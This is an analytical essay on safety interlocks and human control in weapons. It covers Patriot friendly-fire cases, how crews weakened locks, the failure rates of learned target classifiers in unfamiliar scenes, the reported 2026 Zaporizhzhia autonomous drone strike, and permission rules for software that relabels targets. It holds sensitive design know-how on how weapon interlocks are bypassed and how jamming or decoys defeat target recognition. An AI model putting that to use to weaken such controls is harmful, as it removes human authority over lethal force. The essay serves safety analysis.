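In the second shoot-down, on 2 April, the battery fired when nobody intended it to fire at that moment. Paul Scharre recounts the incident in his 2018 book *Army of None*. After the loss of the Tornado, the Army had crews keep their launchers in standby, where they could not fire, but the software of the battery involved was still in automatic mode. When what looked like an incoming ballistic missile appeared on the screen, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" so they could respond if the threat proved real. The software had already classified the object as a valid target,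 and only standby was preventing a launch. Once the launchers were ready, the system fired. The object was a US Navy F/A-18, and its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

Standby had been working as an interlock, but crews also used the order that released it to get prepared. Because the system was in automatic mode, "ready" amounted to permission to fire, whereas in semi-automatic mode the crew would still have had a decision to make. A designer could separate getting ready from permission to fire by making the system return to semi-automatic whenever the launchers leave standby, so that nobody could start automatic fire without choosing it. That would delay the response to a real missile by a few seconds.

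Another American fighter bombed a Patriot radar that was mistakenly tracking it, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the main combat phase, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. The proportion was this high partly because real targets were rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared about 41,000 coalition flights with nine engagements of ballistic missiles in its review of Patriot's performance. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the missile symbols would have been wrong.

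The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its crews should have had a larger part in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. The board also criticised the system's poor identification of friendly aircraft and the failure to combine Patriot's data with that of other sensors. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board was "puzzled" that a known weakness had never gained enough support for a proper fix. It still called the system a substantial success, counting eight Iraqi missiles destroyed and possibly a ninth, according to MIT Technology Review.

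The British board called for closer coordination between the people who planned the use of airspace and those who operated in it, and for research into how the Tornado's transponder could fail. The commander who reviewed its work added an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The procedural check can catch a failure that the warning equipment misses, and the warning can alert the crew if they skip the check.

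Giving the crew more control does not solve the problem by itself. According to *Not by widgets alone* in Armed Forces Journal, the general who asked the U.S. Army Research Laboratory to study the crews worried about a "lack of vigilance" and an "unwarranted trust in automation". A crew with one minute, one screen and training that favours firing early will probably approve most of what the software proposes. To do better, the crew needs information the software doesn't have, or time for the track to change.

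### How people weaken locks

Crews usually weaken a lock because it slows them down. If they leave the firing key in its switch, nobody has to look for it, but anyone who reaches the console can turn it. A turned key is then no longer evidence that the person responsible for it agreed to the shot.

Taiwan's safety connectors worked much like keys. They were supposed to be kept in the armoury, where anyone taking one had to sign for it. The Control Yuan found that only four of the 12 ships kept them there, while five kept them in the captain's cabin and three in the weapons officer's. A captain's cabin may be quite secure, but without a record of who took a connector and when, nobody could tell from the log that five had left the armoury for a drill that needed two.

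Designers sometimes build in a way to override an interlock. Some American naval equipment has a "battle short", a switch that bypasses protective interlocks so that the equipment keeps running in combat, even at the risk of damaging itself or injuring someone. This makes sense for a radar that would otherwise shut down from overheating while a missile is approaching. Overriding a fire-authorisation interlock is more dangerous, because it removes the protection when the crew is most frightened and hurried. An override is less likely to become the normal setting if it expires after a few minutes and needs a second person's consent.

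A working lock is also useless if everyone knows the code. Robert McNamara, as US defence secretary, had pressed for coded locks on Minuteman nuclear missiles. In 2004 Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, alleged that Strategic Air Command, which operated the missiles, had set the codes to eight zeros because it feared that codes would delay a launch in wartime. Blair wrote that the crews' checklist included making sure the dials still showed zeros, and that this lasted until 1977.

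The Air Force denied this in a statement to Congress that became public in 2014, saying that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman missile. Blair's account is first-hand and specific, but it is one man's recollection of events three decades earlier. The Air Force had access to the records but also had a reputation to protect, and it does not appear to have released documents that would settle the matter. If Blair was right, the code added nothing to the other safeguards, which included requiring several officers to act together.

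### Who answers for a wrong launch

When a procedure is broken, the blame falls on individuals, often junior ones. A Taiwanese court sentenced Kao to 18 months in prison, his chief to two years, and a third member of the navy to a prison term, according to the Taipei Times. The Control Yuan placed responsibility higher, calling the accident a failure of internal control across the whole navy. Its official gazette, *監察院公報*, records that it also impeached commanders and officials of the centre that ran the readiness tests.

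After the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, the Navy at first blamed the crew. Ding (2024) notes that later investigations pointed to the ship's navigation software, and that the Navy's review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators. Investigators who start by looking for who broke a rule can easily miss a design that made the rule hard to follow.

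A clear account of the facts may not lead to a legal remedy. Turkish sailors sued over the *Muavenet*, and Schlesinger (1996), in *Aketepe v. United States*, stated as fact that neither deliberate misconduct nor equipment failure had caused the launch. Judge Black, writing for the appeals court, held that the claims of about 300 sailors raised a political question that courts could not decide.

Interlocks can improve accountability if they record who released them. On the *Saratoga*, investigators had to reconstruct a chain of spoken orders passed through one sailor's headset. A key that only the officer in charge could turn, or a signed electronic authorisation, would have left evidence of whether he had consented. But if an interlock fails, responsibility may be spread among a designer, a manufacturer, a maintenance crew and the official who accepted the risk, perhaps 20 years earlier.

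### When a person stops the shot

The best argument for relying on trained people is that they can stop a wrong shot that no designer foresaw. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. Petrov's job was to report and not to fire, but reporting the attack as real could have led to a rushed decision by the people with authority to fire.

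No interlock would have checked whether a five-missile attack made sense. Supporters of procedures can also argue that war produces new situations faster than engineers can write conditions for them.

But successes like Petrov's are memorable partly because they are unusual, and no one has counted how often people in his position got it wrong. He also had advantages that the Patriot crew lacked, including a second source of information. On the *Saratoga*, the sailor at the launcher questioned the order, as a good procedure would require, but his question reached only a man who shared the mistaken belief.

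The other reply is that an authorisation lock still lets people refuse. A person can withhold permission, or decline to press the button, for a reason no designer thought of. Petrov's example is therefore a reason to keep a person in the decision, but not to remove the lock.

The remaining argument for procedures is that people can break them when a shot is justified. If a missile is seconds away and the officer who should approve the response is dead, a captain can fire anyway, but an interlock without an override would block the shot. How much that matters depends on the weapon.

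### Dividing the work

Interlocks suit conditions that are simple to measure and must hold every time, whatever the crew believes. For example, an interlock should prevent a live missile from firing during a drill, a gun from firing at its own ship, and any weapon from firing on an expired authorisation, however urgent the request. Swain and Guttmann's figures suggest that people will miss such conditions at least once in every few thousand attempts, and more often when tired or rushed.

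People are better than interlocks at judging what a situation means, such as whether an order makes sense, whether an object's behaviour matches its label, or whether an enemy is surrendering. To do this, they need time, a source of information besides the screen, and a way to reach whoever gave the order. When a weapon must respond within seconds, a commander has to make those judgements beforehand, and an interlock can then keep the weapon within the limits the commander set.

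Most systems use both interlocks and procedures because each depends on the other. Operators have to fit the connectors, turn the keys and notice when a switch has stuck, and interlocks can catch some of the steps they forget. The combination is weakest when a single belief determines how operators handle every interlock. The *Saratoga*'s crew believed the attack was real, so they released each interlock in turn and would have set another switch at the same launcher to "arm" as well.

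## Can an interlock work with a learned target classifier?

When a weapon uses a learned classifier, the label on the operator's screen depends on it, and so does any rule that allows shots only at tanks. The simplest case is a classifier whose numerical parameters stay fixed once the weapon enters service. It gives the same answer to the same picture every time, so engineers can test exactly the program that the weapon will carry. (A model that changes in service loses this advantage.)

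### What a confidence score means

The classifier calculates a raw score for each category on its list and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The usual formula, called softmax, raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total. Suppose a classifier has only three categories and a combine harvester comes into view:

| Category | Raw score | *e* to that power | Confidence |
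|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 5.0 | 148.4 | 97.1% |
| Lorry | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.8% |
| Car | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.1% |

The 97 per cent means only that the picture fits "tank" much better than "lorry" or "car". Harvesters are not among the classifier's categories, and the percentages add up to 100 whatever the picture shows.

A classifier's confidence score is the probability that it is right only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 97 per cent of the objects it labels with 97 per cent confidence belong to the category it named. Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that many modern neural networks were overconfident, and that a simple adjustment after training removed most of the overconfidence. But engineers fit the adjustment to a particular set of pictures, and it may not work for pictures of a different kind.

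A crew also can't rely on falling scores to warn them that the classifier is failing. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) examines methods that estimate a radar detector's performance from its own outputs, without anyone checking whether those outputs are correct. One common family of these methods tended to overestimate the detector's performance when conditions changed.

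### When most objects are not targets

Even a classifier with well-measured accuracy can be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose a drone's camera passes over 100,000 objects, of which one in 1,000 is a tank, and the classifier is right 99 per cent of the time on tanks and on everything else alike:

```
tanks           100 × 0.99     =    99 correct alarms
other objects   99,900 × 0.01  =   999 false alarms
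correct share   99 / 1,098     ≈     9 per cent
```

False alarms outnumber correct ones because so few of the objects are tanks. To find the same 99 tanks and be right in nine alarms out of ten, the classifier could mislabel only about one in 9,000 of the other objects. Patriot crews had the same problem in 2003, when there were few real missiles and thousands of friendly flights.

A second look at each object would help a great deal if the errors were independent. About 98 tanks and ten other objects would be classified as tanks both times, so 91 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. But a harvester that resembles a tank in one frame will probably resemble one in the next, and the classifier would then make the same mistake twice.

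Knowledge from outside the classifier is more useful. If scouts report one tank among ten vehicles in a field, and the drone searches only that field, about 92 per cent of its alarms should be right. The improvement comes from the scouts' report, because searching a random area of the map would reduce the number of alarms but still leave about 9 per cent of them right.

### How far accuracy falls in new conditions

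The 99 per cent in that example would be optimistic in unfamiliar surroundings. Some of the clearest recent measurements concern synthetic aperture radar, which uses radar echoes to build a picture of the ground and works at night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) divides the task into detecting possible targets and classifying them. It lists the ability to cope with new target types and unseen imaging conditions among the qualities a system needs.

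Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how well current networks meet that requirement. The first data set, MSTAR, contains radar images of ten types of military vehicle and has been the field's main benchmark for more than 25 years. A modern network identified 99.1 per cent of its test images correctly. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained the network on the thin frame of ground that was left. It still identified 73.3 per cent correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The ground around each vehicle type looked much the same in the training and test images, so a network could score well without using the vehicle.

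In a newer set, ATRNet-STAR, researchers had photographed 40 types of civilian vehicle by radar in several kinds of terrain. Shaya trained a network on images from sandstone and bare soil and tested it on images from factories, city streets and woodland:

| What the network could see | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
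| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Removing the background raised accuracy in new scenes by eight percentage points, so what the network had learned about the ground in its training scenes was making it less accurate. Even when it saw only the vehicle, it was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. More training data did not solve the problem either. SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images, reached only 16.8 per cent accuracy on whole images from the new scenes.

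Accuracy also fell when the viewing angle changed. Shaya gave each network 230 images of every vehicle type and varied how steeply the radar looked down. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Some types did even worse when they lacked angles that other types had. When no type had training images from the test angle, and the nearest were 45 degrees away, accuracy was 22.4 per cent. When only a few types lacked such images, accuracy on those types fell to 9.0 per cent, because the network labelled most of their images as a better-covered type. An army probably has many more images of enemy tanks than of farm machinery. If the same effect occurs there, the network would tend to label harvesters as tanks when it had no training images of harvesters from that angle.

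These figures come from one author's preprint, but the ATRNet-STAR developers had already published results between 12.9 and 33.6 per cent for the same change of scene. The preprint's figures also overstate the danger in one respect, because the network had to choose among 40 civilian types, and confusing two models of van would not matter in a weapon. A test of only whether an object is a tank would probably give higher scores. The gap between the first column and the second is still relevant, since a developer who tested only in familiar scenes would have reported 96.8 per cent.

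Classifiers that use ordinary camera images have similar trouble. *SULAND v2* (2026) compares programs that detect landmines in images from drones and ground robots. The programs that ranked highest in familiar conditions did not rank highest in new ones, and larger models did not consistently keep more of their accuracy. A buyer therefore cannot assume that the largest classifier, or the one that scores best on a standard test, will be robust.

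### Locks that use the label and locks that do not

Suppose an uncrewed launcher's classifier has labelled a harvester as a tank. Some locks check the classifier's own output, and others check something measured separately:

| Lock | What it checks | Does it stop the shot at the harvester? |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted categories | The label | No |
| Minimum confidence | The score | Only if the score happens to be low |
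| Permitted area | Position | Only outside the area |
| Time limit | Clock | Only after the permission expires |
| Shot limit | Number of launches | Only once the limit is reached |
| Human approval | A person's judgement | Only if the person notices the mistake |

A lock that allows fire only on permitted categories of target inherits all the classifier's errors. If tanks are permitted and the classifier calls one harvester in 100 a tank, the lock will allow the weapon to fire on one harvester in 100. Even a mathematical proof that the lock works would show only that it responds correctly to the label, not that the label is correct. A confidence threshold is somewhat better, since wrong labels often have lower scores, but it doesn't stop confident errors such as the harvester labelled a tank with 97 per cent confidence.

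The locks on area, time and number of shots still limit the harm when the classifier is wrong, provided their own measurements don't come from it. Suppose a launcher carries eight missiles, fires at every alarm, and only 9 per cent of alarms are right. With all eight missiles it would hit about seven wrong objects on average. If it were permitted only two shots, it would hit just under two, although each shot would still be as likely to be a mistake.

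Some separate measurements can prevent mistakes as well as limit them. If a ship's gun fires only at objects approaching faster than sound, it cannot fire at a rescue helicopter, however the classifier labels it, as long as the radar measures speed directly. This works where targets differ physically from everything else nearby. Tanks and harvesters both cross fields slowly, so a speed threshold would not distinguish them.

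Human approval can also prevent a mistake, but only if the operator has evidence that did not pass through the classifier, such as a clear picture, a second sensor or a scout's report. Without such evidence, the operator is mostly approving the classifier's label, and the lock still depends on the classifier.

### Can a lock detect unfamiliar objects?

If a classifier fails mainly on objects and scenes unlike its training data, a second program could try to recognise those cases and block the shot. Researchers call recognising such inputs out-of-distribution detection. One simple method rejects any input for which the classifier's highest confidence score is low, while others measure how far the network's internal representation of the input is from those of the training examples.

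Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain where such detectors fit in safety engineering. Developers first define an operational design domain, the conditions in which they claim the system is safe. Nobody can assume that the safety guarantees hold outside that domain, so the system needs a way to detect when it has left. Fog thicker than the designers expected can put the system outside its domain, as can a camera fault or a loose mounting that blurs the picture.

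A classifier can fail even inside its domain, because a model never covers all of it. The York researchers use the example of a driverless car built for Europe. A Chinese road sign is outside the car's domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training data may have included too few examples for the car to learn the sign. The car may also have failed to learn a sign because of how its developers set up the training. For a weapon built to find tanks in farmland, a harvester could fall into any of these groups, depending on whether the developers overlooked harvesters, photographed too few of them, or trained the network badly.

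A detector is most likely to catch an object that looks strange. It is less likely to catch a harvester that looks like an ordinary tank to the network, and an operator is also most likely to miss that error. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for detecting unknown objects in pictures, sorts those objects by how closely they resemble the known categories. It counts the unknown objects that a program overlooks separately from those it mislabels as something known. For a weapon, mislabelling is much worse, because the weapon would not target a harvester it had overlooked.

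Published scores for detecting unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs fall far short of what a safety interlock needs. OpenOOD v1.5, a 2023 benchmark by Jingyang Zhang and colleagues, included a test in which the unfamiliar categories resembled the familiar ones. Given one picture of each kind, the standard baseline method correctly picked out the unfamiliar one only about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best methods did somewhat better. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) found that current methods also filter out unfamiliar inputs only imperfectly when networks adjust themselves during use.

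Even with a much better detector, most of the alarms left from the drone's 1,098 would be false. Suppose that half of its 999 false alarms come from unfamiliar objects, and that a detector blocks 90 per cent of those while wrongly blocking 5 per cent of all other alarms. About 94 correct alarms and 524 false ones would remain, raising the share of correct alarms from 9 to 15 per cent.

On this evidence, no such detector is reliable enough to be the lock a weapon's safety depends on. It can still serve as an extra check that can refuse a shot but never permit one. It then cannot cause a false release by itself, though it might do so indirectly if commanders relaxed another lock because they trusted the detector. The drawback is false refusals, which will come in bursts. When an army moves from farmland into a city, a detector that works well will flag almost everything as unfamiliar and block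 almost every shot. The crew will then want to switch it off, even though the classifier is least reliable there.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others. It hit the wall of an apartment building beside a petrol station and exploded near people sheltering there. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times investigated the attack, drawing on Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators, and published its findings on 24 August.

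According to the Hindustan Times article *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, Russian operators launched drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line without designating a target there. They left the software to find a type of object it had learned to recognise, most likely propane tanks. More usually, an operator picks the target and the software only steers the drone through the final seconds, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy.

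Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none in the group was transmitting radio signals. In wreckage, investigators found the Jetson Orin, a minicomputer from the American chipmaker Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. Its contents were not encrypted, so specialists could see stored pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that showed what kinds of object it was meant to attack.

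Accounts differ on which drone that computer came from. Meduza and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* describe an unencrypted module from the attack itself. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the computers were found in the wreckage of other Russian drones. The reporters saw modules in two unexploded drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it had made the modules. Their article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

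The claim that this drone chose its own target is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* ("Russia is testing a new AI weapon. There are first victims") points out that a missing antenna would not prove it, because a drone can also fly a preprogrammed route. The stored code is stronger evidence. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports a precedent, another Molniya that an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister had described as having a camera and a computer but no control antenna. The claim that the drone selected the propane tanks is also an inference, since it hit a wall before it reached anything it might have selected. All the expert findings come from one side in the war, and Outlook India (2026) notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed them.

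Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. According to Rzeczpospolita, she said this would be the case if the findings were confirmed.

If the account is right, a better classifier would probably not have saved anyone. The software may well have recognised the propane tanks correctly. People died because the drone failed to clear a building on the way, and because its operators had sent it to a petrol station in a city. A lock on permitted categories would not have stopped the attack, nor would a check that the drone was in the area its operators had chosen. A shot limit would have made little difference because the drone could attack only once.

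Two other locks could have made a difference. The first would have required a person to approve the target during the final approach. It would have needed a radio link or a cable, and the drone had no antenna. If the lock blocked attacks by default, a drone without a link would not have attacked at all, which helps to explain why an army facing heavy jamming might leave such a lock out. An operator who saw people by the wall could have called off the attack, but he might equally have approved it, given where he had sent the drone.

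The second is a lock on the warhead that permits detonation only within a few metres of the chosen target. With this lock, the warhead would not have detonated when the drone hit the apartment building. But a small aircraft navigating by stored pictures may not know its own position and the target's precisely enough for the lock to work, and the falling drone could still have hurt someone. If the drone had reached the tanks, neither lock would have protected people standing next to them. The operators apparently meant to attack the station, and an interlock can only restrict a weapon to what its users have authorised.

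According to Tom's Hardware, the city's defenders have since tried to confuse the drones' image recognition by propping plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks. A drone set by default not to attack when it recognises nothing would fly on or crash, while one that must pick the best match available might target something else nearby.

### Would a tired crew do better?

Supporters can reply, as Arkin did for his governor, that a learned classifier should be compared with people rather than with perfection. Crews also mislabel what they see, especially at the end of a night shift with a minute to decide, and software does not get tired. An artillery shell cannot change course when a bus arrives, and Rzeczpospolita reports the related argument that a well-trained autonomous drone could be more precise than traditional munitions because it can still assess the scene just before impact.

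The argument is plausible, and a shell is a fair comparison where an army would otherwise have fired one, but the published figures do not test the argument. According to Hindustan Times, Ukraine's defence ministry reported in September that AI-guided drones were making ten times as many successful strikes as at the start of the year. That figure counts hits but not attempts or mistakes, and it could rise simply because more drones carry the software. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law claims that its guidance module raises hit rates two to five times. In both cases a person chooses the target and the software helps to hit it, so neither figure shows whether software chooses targets better than people do.

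A proper test would show the same scenes to crews working alone, to the classifier alone, and to crews using the classifier. Most scenes should contain no target, as in real use, and many should show terrain, weather or viewing angles missing from the training data. Some should contain objects that fit none of the classifier's categories. The crews should include both rested people and people at the end of a long shift. All crews should have the same time and information they would have in combat. People independent of the developer should choose the scenes and keep them secret until the test.

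The scoring has to separate missed targets from attacks on the wrong object, because a crew that rarely fires will miss more targets but attack fewer wrong objects. To show that either side attacks a wrong object in fewer than one in 10,000 scenes, testers would need about 30,000 scenes without a target and no mistakes in any of them. One crew could not view that many, but 100 crews could view 300 each. The scenes must differ, since thousands of frames of the same field are close to a single trial.

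The test should also record whether the crews and the classifier make mistakes on the same objects. Suppose each mistakes one harvester in 100 for a target. If their errors are unrelated, requiring both to agree before the weapon fires would allow attacks on one harvester in 10,000. If both fail on the same blurred images, the rate would be nearly one in 100, and waiting for the crew's approval would prevent almost none of the classifier's mistaken attacks.

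## What if the system revises its own target classifications?

A classifier with fixed parameters can still change its label for an object when it gets better data. This might have saved the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, since the software would probably have relabelled the aircraft if the battery had held fire. But software can also relabel something harmless as a target, possibly when nobody can object.

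### Three kinds of revision

The smallest revision is a new label for one tracked object. The model stays the same, but a new radar reading or camera angle changes its output. Fielded weapons already relabel objects this way, as the Patriot case shows.

A change to the model's parameters has a wider effect, because it can alter the label of every object the weapon detects. Developers can retrain a model at their own site and send out a new version. In continual learning, the weapon keeps adjusting its parameters using data it collects in service.

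No public source appears to document a fielded weapon that retrains its own target classifier. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes two attacks in 2026 in which drones reportedly chose their own targets, and notes that neither involved a system adapting to battlefield data. One was the July strike on Zaporizhzhia. In the other, ten Ukrainian drones without a communications link reportedly found and attacked Russian soldiers. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), that claim comes from a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not officially confirmed it.

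The list of categories that count as targets can also grow. Commanders can already add a type of vehicle by hand. A weapon that widened the list by itself might start attacking buses after its software had repeatedly detected soldiers getting out of them. It could do this even if the software correctly labelled every bus as a bus. Weapons that widen their own target lists seem to be only a possibility so far, though legislators have begun drafting rules against them.

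### The gap between approval and firing

Programmers have long dealt with a fault called "time of check to time of use". A program checks that a user is allowed to open a file, but before the program opens it, somebody swaps in another file with the same name, so the check no longer applies.

A weapon has the same gap. Suppose a person approves an object at 10:00 under the label "armoured vehicle", and the missile leaves at 10:01. During that minute the software may relabel the object as a bus, or the tracker may attach the object's number to something else. A new model may replace the one that supplied the label, and it might never have proposed this target. In all these cases the authorisation token still has a valid signature and has not expired.

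Engineers can narrow the gap by repeating the check just before launch. They can't close it completely, because the missile takes time to arrive.

### Track 17 and track 18

Suppose an operator approves an attack on track 17, which the software has labelled an armoured vehicle. Track 18 is a bus on the same road. The link to the operator drops, and 20 seconds later the software relabels the bus as an armoured vehicle.

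The table shows what each of four locks would do. In one of the last two columns, the tracker also confuses the vehicles and gives the relabelled bus the number 17. In the other, a new model goes into use before the shot.

| What the lock checks | Track 17, unchanged | Track 18, the relabelled bus | The relabelled bus, now numbered 17 | Track 17, after a change of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label (any armoured vehicle) | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits if the label stays the same |
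| Track (number 17 only) | Permits | Refuses | Permits | Permits |
| Area and time | Permits within the limits | Permits within the limits | Permits within the limits | Permits within the limits |
| Evidence and model version | Permits | Refuses | Refuses if the bus looks different enough | Refuses |

The label lock turns approval of one vehicle into permission to attack a whole category, including anything the software adds to that category later. The area and time lock does not distinguish between the vehicles. The track lock stops the attack on track 18, but if the tracker reassigns the number 17 to the bus, the lock will allow an attack on the bus.

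The evidence lock requires the token to record what the operator approved, such as the vehicle's picture, size, speed and position, along with the exact model version. Just before the weapon fires, a program compares this record with the current readings. This lock gives the best protection in the table, but it blocks a valid shot at track 17 after the model changes. A designer can combine it with the track, area and time locks so that the weapon fires only if all four permit the shot.

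No operator selected track 18, so attacking it would go beyond what a semi-autonomous weapon is meant to do under the American definition. The Department of Defense directive also requires a weapon to end an engagement, or get more input from the operator before continuing, if it cannot complete the engagement within limits consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. With the link down, the weapon cannot get that input, so it must end the engagement.

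### A one-way rule

A simple rule protects the relabelled bus. The weapon may engage only what is in both the approved set and the current classification:

```
approved by the operator      A      =  {17}
now classified as targets     C      =  {17, 18}
may engage                    A ∩ C  =  {17}
```

If the software later relabels track 17 as a bus, C becomes {18} and the weapon may engage nothing. Revision can therefore remove permission, but it cannot add an object that the operator did not approve. A new model or a longer list of categories changes only C, so the rule covers those revisions too.

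This works only if A lists particular objects. If the operator approves "armoured vehicles in this valley", relabelling the bus as an armoured vehicle puts it in both sets. Weapons that choose their targets after activation need broader approvals like this, so the meaning of "armoured vehicle" also has to stay fixed.

One fix is to keep the model that was in use at the time of approval, say version 12, and have the weapon fire only if both it and version 13 label the object an armoured vehicle. If each version recognises 95 per cent of real armoured vehicles, the pair will accept between 90 and 95 per cent, depending on how much their misses overlap. However, the weapon has to run two models at once, and both may mistake a bus seen from an unusual angle for an armoured vehicle. Approving a category therefore gives less protection than approving a list of objects, even with this precaution.

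#### When the tracker confuses two objects

Suppose the vehicles tracked as 17 and 18 pass behind a building and the tracker swaps their numbers. If the software still labels the bus a bus, the one-way rule blocks the shot, because number 17 is no longer classified as a target. If the software has also relabelled the bus as a target, number 17 is in both sets and the weapon may fire at it. The rule also fails when both labels are correct but only one vehicle is a legitimate target, such as when an enemy tank and a friendly tank swap numbers.

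Such swaps can be frequent when the detection software is poor. Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, tested software that finds small drones in thermal video. They counted 135 identity switches in 39,055 frames, which would be about one every 12 seconds at 25 frames a second. The drones were tiny and the detector performed badly, so a good tracker following tanks should do much better. Still, a track number alone is weak proof that an object is the one the operator approved.

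#### When the evidence check is too strict

An evidence check can catch a swap by comparing pictures, but a tank also looks different after it turns a corner. The designer has to decide how much difference to accept. Suppose the tracker has swapped two objects in one engagement out of 100, and the designer can choose between two settings:

| Setting | Swaps caught | Valid shots refused | Wrong shots in 10,000 engagements | Valid shots refused in 10,000 engagements |
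|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 3% | 10 | 297 |
| Strict | 99% | 20% | 1 | 1,980 |

The strict setting prevents nine more wrong shots and refuses 1,683 more valid ones, or 187 for each wrong shot prevented. As with other false refusals, whether that is an acceptable trade-off depends on the weapon. These figures are invented, but choosing a sensible setting for a real check would require similar measurements.

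### When should permission come back?

The one-way rule lets the weapon fire if the software relabels track 17 from armoured vehicle to bus and back again, because the vehicle returns to both sets. A stricter version would require a new approval after any removal, but then one bad picture could end the mission if the link is down.

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, proposed an answer in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy. He describes a loitering munition that loses its link and satellite navigation while smoke or decoys interfere with its view. The software correctly reduces what the munition may do. Then a clean position update arrives, or a track steadies for a few seconds. If the software restores permissions by reversing the steps that removed them, the munition can regain full permission as soon as one reading crosses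 a threshold, and an enemy who can influence that reading can influence when the weapon may fire.

Oktenli's rule is to withdraw permission immediately and restore it slowly. Designers would first state what evidence each kind of action requires, since a weapon needs less evidence to follow an object than to attack it. If a required condition fails, the weapon loses permission for that action. To regain it, the weapon needs evidence that remains good for long enough, confirmation from an independent source, new input from the operator, or some combination of these.

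The restored permission applies only to the evidence on which it was granted. If the target track, navigation solution or model version changes before the shot, the old authorisation is no longer valid. Oktenli also wants testers to attack the recovery step, plot what the weapon is permitted to do throughout the attack, and show whether old evidence remains in use after a version change.

He does not propose one waiting time for every weapon, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose software labels 25 pictures a second and randomly mislabels a real tank in one picture out of 100. If permission returns with the next correct picture, the weapon is allowed to fire 99 per cent of the time. If it must wait for a second of correct pictures, this falls to 78 per cent (0.99²⁵), and with a ten-second wait it falls to 8 per cent. Real mistakes tend to come in clusters, which would make the interruptions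 fewer and longer, but a long wait still causes many false refusals.

Waiting works well against labels that keep changing, but badly against a consistent mistake. A bus that resembles an armoured vehicle from one side may keep the wrong label for all ten seconds. In that case, the independent confirmation matters much more than the delay. Oktenli offers it as one option among several, but it looks close to essential for identifying a target.

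Engineers use unequal thresholds, known as hysteresis, to stop machines from switching back and forth. A thermostat might turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) cites a result from control theory that a system can become unstable if it switches too quickly between modes, even if each mode is stable. Staying in each mode long enough on average is enough to prevent this. The result supports waiting as a way to prevent rapid switching, but a designer can't use it to work out how long a weapon should wait before its label is trustworthy.

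The requirement to tie permission to evidence also needs interpretation. Oktenli's list of things that must not change includes the "sensor frame". If this means the camera's latest picture, it changes many times a second and permission would lapse almost immediately. A working design must tolerate some change, and tolerating more would reduce refused shots but increase the risk of wrong ones.

#### The jamming objection

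Oktenli raises the objection that if a weapon loses permission when its evidence gets worse, an enemy can jam it continuously to create a safe area. He replies that the enemy is already attacking the weapon's sensors and communications, and that leaving its permissions unchanged does not defeat the jamming but "simply converts uncertainty into permission."

He also argues that the weapon should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. It might still navigate, follow the target, relay data or return to a set area. It could still attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, but would need outside confirmation for others. Restoring permissions slowly also guards against intermittent interference, which can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate.

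This answers the claim that permissions should stay as they are, but it doesn't remove the drawback. An enemy tank crew under a jammer is safe from a munition that may follow them but not fire. If permission to fire is restored slowly, the crew can stay protected after the jamming ends. Using several sensors reduces this problem for targets that those sensors can identify reliably. For other targets, an army has to accept losing some attacks to avoid firing without reliable identification.

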